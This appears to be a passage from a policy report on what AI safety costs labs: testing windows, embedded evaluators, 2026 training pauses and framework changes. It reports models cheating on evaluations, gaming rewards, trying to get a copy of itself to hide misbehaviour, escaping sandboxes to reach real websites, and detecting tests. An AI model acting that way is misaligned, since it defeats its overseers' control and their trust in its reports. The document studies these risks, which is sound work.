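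### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The OpenAI Foundation's pledge is far larger than the others. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit parent became the OpenAI Foundation and received a stake in the company then worth about $130 billion. The Foundation said it would commit $25 billion to two areas: health and curing diseases, and technical solutions to "AI resilience".

The pledge had no deadline and no set split between the two areas, and how much it is worth to safety depends on both. If the Foundation spends the money over ten years and gives half to AI resilience, that area receives $1.25 billion a year, equal to 6.5% of OpenAI's R&D spending in 2025. If it takes 25 years and gives resilience a tenth, the figure is $100 million a year, or 0.5%. In March 2026 the Foundation said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, but that sum also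 covered other areas, including life sciences and the effect of AI on jobs.

"AI resilience" also covers more than making models safe. The Foundation compared it with the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet to protect hospitals, banks and power grids. A vaccine programme against engineered viruses could qualify without changing how OpenAI trains or tests its models. Such a programme would reduce the harm from an unsafe system but would not change the alignment cost.

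The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its shares, so it can pay for grants by selling some of them. The money does not come out of the company's budget, and no team at OpenAI loses computing power or time. The pledge is therefore evidence of what the Foundation's directors are willing to give away, but little evidence of what the company's managers would give up when safety and a product compete for the same resources.

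For all of these programmes, the sum promised is much clearer than the sum paid. A company that makes grants directly can announce a total without ever reporting who received how much. The Foundation must disclose more, because American charities have to list their larger grants in their annual tax returns. Those returns usually appear many months after the year they cover, so outsiders will be able to check the first full year of the $25 billion pledge only well after the announcements about it.

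## How long models are tested before release

A lab's accounts do not show the income it loses while it holds back a finished model for testing. Outsiders estimate this cost from the *testing window*, the time between testers' first access to a model and its release. Journalists and researchers have reported windows ranging from six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 to a few days for some later models. These figures cover different groups of testers and different versions of each model, so testing time may have fallen less than they suggest.

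### From a trained model to a launch

Before releasing a model, a lab tests it for dangerous abilities. Outside groups run further tests, often at the same time. The lab then fixes what it can, perhaps by training the model to refuse more requests or by adding a classifier, and ideally repeats the tests on the fixed version. Finally, managers decide whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises them on which safeguards it needs.

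OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside groups that test for a particular danger with their own methods, specialists who try the model on tasks from their own field, and reviewers who assess the company's experiments. A review makes sense when few outsiders could repeat the experiment. Before releasing gpt-oss, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible to see what a malicious user might achieve. Outside experts spent several weeks checking its methods, and OpenAI changed the experiment as a result.

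Suppose a lab plans four weeks of testing, two weeks of fixes, one week of retesting and one week for the decision. Training then finishes three weeks late. The lab can postpone the launch by three weeks, or it can try to keep the date by saving time elsewhere:

- It can start the tests late and give testers one week instead of four.
- It can drop the slowest tests, such as those that require extra training of the model.
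- It can give testers an earlier *checkpoint*, a version of the model saved before training finished, so that testing and training overlap.
- It can release the fixed model without testing it again.

A testing window can look generous when testers receive an earlier checkpoint instead of the final model. If they receive one three weeks before training ends, they get their full four weeks and the launch stays on schedule, but they spend most of that time on a model that the lab is still changing. Labs do this partly to save time, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also point out that a model may change a good deal during the 20 business days before its release. A lab can give testers both a long window and the final version only by holding back a finished model, which is the expensive part.

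### Six months for GPT-4, days for o3

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its safety testing as it prepared to release o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (Investing.com, 2025) cites eight people familiar with the matter, who said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models and that testing had become less thorough. GPT-4 was tested for six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times's sources attributed the cuts to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes one tester as saying "This is when we should be more cautious, not less", and adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

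All three articles rely on the same Financial Times report, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is fairly strong evidence that the testing periods were short, because eight people agreed and OpenAI defended the speed rather than denying it. The comparison with GPT-4 is weaker, because the six months seem to cover all the testing of GPT-4, whereas the few days are what particular people had with newer models. Someone who joined the GPT-4 tests in the last week would also have had only days.

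The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for about a week. If that is right, most of the reduction in testing time came within 14 months of GPT-4's release, well before o3.

The Financial Times also reported complaints about what OpenAI tested. OpenAI had committed to checking for misuse by *fine-tuning* its models, which means training them further on a specialised set of data, and then seeing how much help they could give an attacker. These tests take time, custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly run them only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model.

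A former technical employee called it bad practice for OpenAI to test checkpoints and then keep developing them. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. This may be true, but checking it requires repeating at least some of the tests on the final version, a step the critics thought was missing.

Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, said that OpenAI had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and the company said that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI described in June 2026, gives this some support. It replays earlier conversations with a new model to estimate how the model will behave after launch. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) reports that the method improved OpenAI's risk estimates for several models and helped expose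 one form of misbehaviour before release.

A month later, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) described the limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and designed new tests. Automation speeds up the tests a lab already has, but somebody still needs time with the model to find out which tests are missing.

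### Releases without a completed review

A lab can also save time by skipping the review that should follow the tests. The New Yorker investigation of April 2026 describes several such cases at OpenAI. In December 2022, Sam Altman told the board that a safety panel had approved features planned for GPT-4. Helen Toner, a board member, asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. An employee told another board member, Tasha McCauley, that Microsoft had released an early version of the chatbot in India without completing a required safety review. Altman had not mentioned this to the board.

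The third case concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the model did not need safety approval, and cited the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon. When Murati asked Kwon, he was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

Toner and McCauley later voted to dismiss Altman, and the GPT-4 Turbo story comes from memos that Ilya Sutskever compiled for the board before the vote. All three had a reason to present events unfavourably, but the memos drew on Slack messages from the time, which are harder to dispute than recollections. If the accounts are accurate, they also show a limit of testing time as a measure, because a model can spend months with testers and still reach customers before anyone has approved its release.

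### Did the windows keep shrinking?

Few testers publish how long they had to test a model. Apollo Research, which tests models for *scheming* (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), has assessed more than a dozen releases since 2024. Its *Scheming research* often identifies the version tested but never states how long Apollo had to test it.

The first three testing windows in the table come from the press reports above, and the two for Claude models come from Charnock and colleagues. Most entries on versions come from Apollo. "No figure" means the outside testers' own accounts give none, though a developer's documents might.

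| Model | Release | Reported window | Version that outsiders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about six months | early checkpoints |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about a week | no information |
| o3 | April 2025 | days, sometimes under a week | checkpoints, reportedly |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | one week | early snapshot of its sister model, Opus 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | one week or less | a snapshot |
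| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | no figure | a checkpoint |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | no figure | near-final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | no figure | near-final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | no figure | "representative" final checkpoint |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | no figure | final checkpoint |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report one week of testing, a quarter of that time, in their main text, but less than a week in a footnote about Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute.

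In July 2026 several testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). But Charnock and colleagues note that some evaluations in 2025 had longer time frames and better access than earlier ones, even though outside testers in general still had days rather than weeks. There are too few figures to show a steady decline, and none is for a Google model.

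The length of a testing window can depend heavily on when it is considered closed, as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol shows. On 26 June 2026 OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners in a limited preview requested by the US government, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI released it to the public 13 days later. Those days count only if the window closes at the public release rather than when the first customer receives the model, and they may be longer than the entire window for o3. OpenAI seems to have done some work in that time, since Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI also released its next flagship, Astra, in stages.

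OpenAI also spent "multiple weeks" testing and strengthening GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, according to *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). That is longer than the few days reported for o3, but it covers the company's own work on safeguards, not the time outsiders had to test the model.

### What a tester can do in a week

Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, testers can try familiar prompts and public benchmarks, which is enough to find obvious weaknesses and get a rough idea of what the model can do. They usually don't have time to design a new test, build special software to help the model with its tasks, or repeat a test that went wrong. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability that appears only with the right tools. They can also overestimate how dangerous a model is, because they have no time to check a surprising result.

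Testers also told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other groups, and that the lab limits how much they can use it. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes 50,000 attempts at various tasks, and the connection allows 10,000 a day, divided equally among five groups. Each group can make 2,000 attempts a day, so it needs 25 days to finish and completes 28% of the evaluation in a week. If the lab raised the limit fourfold, each group would finish in just over six days. That would help as much as adding nearly 19 days to the testing period, and it need not delay the launch.

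Some good tests are also too expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder cybersecurity test in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

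Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because labs admit them voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan told Axios. A group that publicly demanded three more weeks might not get access to the next model. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that independent testers, including the US government's own testing centre, CAISI, lack the time and access they need.

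### What testers can see

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why the number of days is a poor summary of a test. METR (2026) does not say how long it had access to the model, but it describes in detail what that access included. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. METR could read the model's raw *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI also answered questions about its safety practices and shared its own benchmark scores and reports of incidents during internal use.

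METR needed this information because its main test gave no usable result. The test estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts:

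| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, but it still concluded from benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities that the model could not fully automate AI research. Running the same tasks for another week would probably not have settled the matter.

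The incident reports described the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, but warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. To rule this out, testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release test does not give them.

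Other outside testers have had much more limited access. When Google DeepMind let outside groups test Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it gave them only a version with safety training and filters, and did not allow fine-tuning. Testers might well learn less about a model's dangerous abilities from a month with such a version than from a week with one that has no filters.

More testing time may not help if the model can tell that it is being tested. In early 2026 Apollo ran preliminary tests on a checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. It saw no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that the situation looked like a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it did not expect to learn much "without substantial further experiments" (quoted in gentic.news, *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*). A count of tests would include this one even though it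 produced no formal result. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators in this position need *white-box* access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

Testers' contracts limit what the public learns. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says OpenAI checked only for confidential material and that METR changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it considers the arrangement an excellent step forward.

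Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 define the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential, along with the testers' own work based on them. If OpenAI decided not to release a model because of what testers found, the testers would need its written permission to say so. In the principles for outside assessors that it published in September 2026, OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it means the public may hear about a danger only after the launch.

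### Testing before the model is finished

In 2025 critics complained that testers were seeing OpenAI's models too early, but by September 2026 Apollo Research was arguing that tests of the final checkpoint come too late. Its main example was the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour, because it arose much earlier in development.

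Apollo gives three reasons for thinking the problem is general. First, labs use models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do harm there, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, put this more strongly in a post that Axios quotes: "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to an alarm, and nobody can test these by prompting a finished product. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

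The complaints of 2025 and 2026 are compatible, because tests of the final version are needed to show what customers will get, and earlier tests are needed to protect the company and everyone its unfinished models might reach. The UK AI Security Institute also favours testing at intervals across a model's life. It suggests testing when a model in training passes the best earlier models on general benchmarks, and again after release if the developer adds significant new tools. On this view, a single window before launch is the wrong measure of how long a model is tested.

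Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders could. But it argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming and spread the cost of that expertise across labs, provided many take part. Apollo would be one of the groups doing this work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Charnock and colleagues note that wider access could also expose a lab's trade secrets and take up staff time in supervising visitors, though they think companies can manage both problems with methods common in other industries.

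### The first embedded evaluators at OpenAI

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. After Anthropic said it would admit such evaluators, Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced a first phase with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

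Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). This is far more time than outside testers usually get. It amounts to 24 person-months, while a team of the same size would have less than one and a half in a one-week window. The team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

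Among the other assignments, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

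Transluce has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It gets access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It may not publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones Apollo's argument is about, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's.

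Critics were most concerned about contact with staff. Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee who thought a manager had cut a test short could therefore raise it with the team only with OpenAI's knowledge. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots."

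Even what the assessors learn from employees may be hard to publish. Apollo must either confirm it independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI. OpenAI can also ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will go further and list the access it asked for and what OpenAI approved or refused. Outsiders never had such a list for the Superalignment team's requests for chips.

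OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and started it voluntarily, but he concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's earlier commitment. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling promises it had made to the White House and did not mention Altman's commitment.

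Apollo Research had warned beforehand, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that such a programme might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a lab's decisions. Apollo said the terms of its own pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. By 4 December, its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six weeks with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

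## Pauses, delayed releases and rules that depend on rivals

Extra weeks of testing cost a lab sales only if it has a model it could otherwise release. A pause in training costs it sales only if the next model comes out later as a result. In both cases, a rough formula gives the price of waiting:

*cost of delay = days of delay × extra daily income from the new model + lost position*

The extra income is what customers would pay on top of what they already pay for the older model. Lost position is the value of the customers, staff and investors who go to a rival in the meantime and don't come back.

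Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would add $10 billion a year to a lab's revenue. Each day of delay would then cost the lab about $27 million in revenue, and two weeks would cost about $384 million, even if rivals gain nothing from the delay. The two-week figure is almost fourteen times the roughly $28 million in OpenAI's three grant programmes for outside researchers. OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was 57 cents per dollar, and at that ratio the lab would lose about $165 million in gross profit over the two weeks.

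A two-week pause in training may delay the release by less than two weeks, because staff can use the time for work they would have had to do later. But the lab still pays for its chips during the pause. If half of Anthropic's compute spending goes to R&D, as in the earlier estimate, that is about $31 million a day. Leaving a fifth of the R&D chips idle for two weeks would waste about $86 million. The lab would lose less if it lent the chips to its safety teams or used them to serve customers.

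Lost market position is the hardest part to estimate, and it depends mostly on what other labs do. If a rival launches a better model during the two weeks and takes 2% of the lab's expected $10 billion for a year, the lab loses another $200 million. This extra loss may be zero if every rival is waiting too.

### The pauses of 2026

| Lab and month | Trigger | What the lab stopped or undid | Length |
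|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A model gaming its rewards | Part of Mythos Preview's training | three days of training lost |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to its production environments | about a month |
| OpenAI, July–August | Hugging Face break-in; Astra's possible hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks; largest run still on hold on 18 August |
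| Anthropic, August | Unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests | Cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | several weeks; some environments still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reaching the live internet during training | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 6 to 11 days, until 1 October |
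| Anthropic, October | Unintended actions on real websites | Live internet access in internal evaluations | not known |

OpenAI's summer slowdown was broader than the two-week pause that most coverage mentioned. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), right after the break-in the company stopped running frontier models on its research clusters in any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement-learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. It also didn't date the two-week pause, which some press reports place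 in July and others in August.

In the same week, The Next Web reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after the incidents it reported in July. It had also paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cybersecurity evaluations. Nolan (2026), writing in Fortune, called Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause.

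Anthropic's two statements may be consistent. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company had argued that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own guardrails. It described the pauses as time to add real-time monitoring and strengthen its *sandboxes*, the sealed computing environments in which models train and take tests. But a list of the industry's pauses made on 20 August would have omitted Anthropic's, and labs may have made other pauses that they never disclosed.

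OpenAI's September pause began with one training run, in which an agent practising a search task was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. On 20 September the agent found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot service. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also acted unexpectedly on federal websites.

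The wider pause may therefore have lasted only six days, or eleven if counted from the incident. At an illustrative $27 million a day, six days would cost about $164 million and eleven about $301 million, assuming that every day of the pause delayed a release.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, without internet access. Three weeks later, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. OpenAI had made the restart conditional on closing the gap and testing its systems further, but those tests evidently missed some vulnerabilities.

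Anthropic's October suspension of live internet access for all its internal evaluations probably cost much less. On 9 October the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Staff can still run most tests offline, but they may learn less about how a model behaves with internet access.

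### Before or after an incident?

Each pause from July onwards followed an incident, but OpenAI's summer slowdown had a second cause. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability under its safety framework, a finding that requires safeguards while the model is still in development.

Anthropic stopped twice in the spring, both times before its public incidents. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody mentioned a reviewer. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits. One reason for the April freeze was that the company had accidentally trained some models on their own chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

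These stops may have prevented something worse. To find out what the checks on its environments had achieved, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which a model had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. The experiment is unusual evidence of what a lab gained from a month's delay, but it probably exaggerates the benefit of the freeze, because even a careless lab would have mixed the faulty environments with many sound ones.

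A lab can pause before an incident only if it detects the danger beforehand. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted bounds.

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Each run would then wait for that evidence by default, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Such documentation is reliable only if its assumptions hold. OpenAI already had a safety case for the run that failed in September, and it rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live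 internet.

### Withheld and withdrawn models

Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5 to partners, for whom it is writing rules on safe use. The company says its generally released models, such as Claude Fable 5, come with classifiers that block malware development and other prohibited hacking. Mythos 5 runs without these safeguards.

This arrangement costs less than withholding a model completely. Suppose the unrestricted model would have added $10 billion a year, the restricted one adds $8 billion, and partners pay another $500 million. The lab gives up $1.5 billion a year, or about $4 million a day, compared with $27 million a day if it withheld the model. Anthropic's account doesn't include figures like these or how long the company held either model back, so we can't tell what the company gave up.

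OpenAI paused internal access to its model for long tasks after staff saw failures that its tests had missed. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI also changed the model's training, because the model remembered instructions less reliably as a task went on. After OpenAI restored access, a monitor could pause a session, and the user then decided whether the model should continue. The pause affected employees rather than customers, so OpenAI lost some employee productivity and perhaps some time before launch.

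### OpenAI's exception for rivals' releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to delay releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks from that ability. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice on safeguards, subject to oversight by a board committee.

The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower its requirements for a kind of danger if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities of that kind and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

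Suppose OpenAI needs six more weeks to finish safeguards that would block 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon. A rival then releases an equally capable model that blocks only 20%. A malicious user could use the rival's model instead, so the six-week delay would protect few people and, at $27 million a day, cost OpenAI more than $1.1 billion. Under the exception, OpenAI might release its model immediately with safeguards that block 50%.

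But the rival might fix its model a month later. OpenAI's model would then be easier to misuse, and if it were open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, OpenAI could not withdraw it. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. If every lab adopted the same exception, the least careful lab's safeguards would become the minimum for all of them. The duty to announce any change does offer protection, because it lets outsiders see when OpenAI has used the exception.

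### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to sound much stricter. Many people understood it to mean that Anthropic would stop building models if they became dangerous faster than it could make them safe, whatever its rivals did. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, summarised the pledge as "they would stop building them".

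In February 2026 Anthropic removed its implied commitment to pause on its own. According to Security Careers Help, which summarises a report by TIME, Anthropic now promises to be more transparent about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It will delay development only if it both considers itself the leader in AI and believes that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

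A delay is much less likely because both conditions must hold. A lab that believed catastrophe was close but thought a rival was slightly ahead would have no duty to wait. If every lab adopted this rule and each thought another was in front, nobody would wait. A delay could also end the lead that justified it, so a company 60 days ahead of its nearest rival could wait for about 60 days before the promise lapsed.

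In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky defends the change, which he led at Anthropic. He helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023 and says that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. METR's original description let a company continue if its rivals' progress was too dangerous and the company had exhausted other ways of preventing the risk, but it then had to state openly that its own development was no longer safe. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a firmer promise.

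Karnofsky's main argument against pausing alone concerns what he calls the "grey zone", where a company can neither show that a model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of misuse was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this position would look alarmist, and that some rivals would use the pause to raise money and hire.

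Karnofsky also thinks the old promise made Anthropic's risk assessments worse. It seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers once models reached abilities that the company's leaders thought reasonably likely within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, perhaps of several years. Declaring that a model had reached those abilities would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that it had not. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. This part of the defence is persuasive because it is awkward for someone at Anthropic to admit, and because any lab that assesses its own models would face the same temptation if following its rule could badly hurt the company.

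Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals that it considers ambitious but achievable. Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain", and expects the embarrassment of missing a public goal to keep staff working towards it. His best evidence is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons, which required many departments to cooperate and which he believes they would not have achieved without the policy. But they achieved it under the old version, when failure could in principle have stopped the company from training new models.

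Karnofsky predicted that no frontier company would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy. Within seven months, OpenAI had paused twice and Anthropic once. These pauses lasted days or weeks and mostly followed incidents rather than a threshold in a safety framework, so they don't clearly refute his prediction. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra come closest to refuting it, because they applied such a threshold.

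In the first critical reply to Karnofsky's post, a reader reported more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The employees had presented it as the firm commitment to hold the company to, unlike vaguer promises about not advancing AI capabilities. The reader agreed with Karnofsky that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and recalled that Anthropic staff had dismissed this objection. So the criticism is mainly that Anthropic benefited from the promise for years and withdrew it before keeping it required sacrifices, rather than that it should have kept an impossible promise.

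In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signatories. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and the organisers also cite the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do.

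The events of the summer partly support both sides. Models had by then broken into real systems, which should have made the danger easier to demonstrate than in February. Yet hours after OpenAI's second pause became news, Condon reported President Trump's view that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". This fits Karnofsky's doubt that one company's pause would move a government. But the leaders of both companies were now calling for a slowdown, which suggests that the evidence had at least changed minds inside the industry.

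### Waiting together

A lab would lose less to its rivals by waiting if they waited too. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not ask for an immediate pause. Anthropic reports that some of its senior leaders signed a letter of this kind.

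Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in September and described possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He suggests compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

This wait would not stop the lab's other research, so the next model would be late by less than the full period. If the new model makes research *s* times faster, a 90-day wait delays its successor by 90 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A model that speeds up research by 30% would delay the successor by about 21 days, which would cost $570 million in the example of a $10 billion successor. If it triples the speed, the delay is 60 days and the cost about $1.6 billion. The rule therefore costs most when AI contributes a lot to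 research, which is also when a mistake could spread fastest from one model to the next.

If every lab had to wait when it reached a given level, the leader would start and finish its wait first, so it would keep most of its lead. A lab that waits alone could lose its lead to rivals that don't wait.

A law could also set a fixed testing period before any internal use. Testers would know how long they had, and the lab could not shorten their time when training finished late. This would largely resolve Apollo Research's complaint that labs use models internally long before outsiders test the final version. The rule would also have to cover checkpoints, or staff could use a version saved the week before. An auditor with the job logs that Dean and Larsen propose could check whether anyone had used the model too early.

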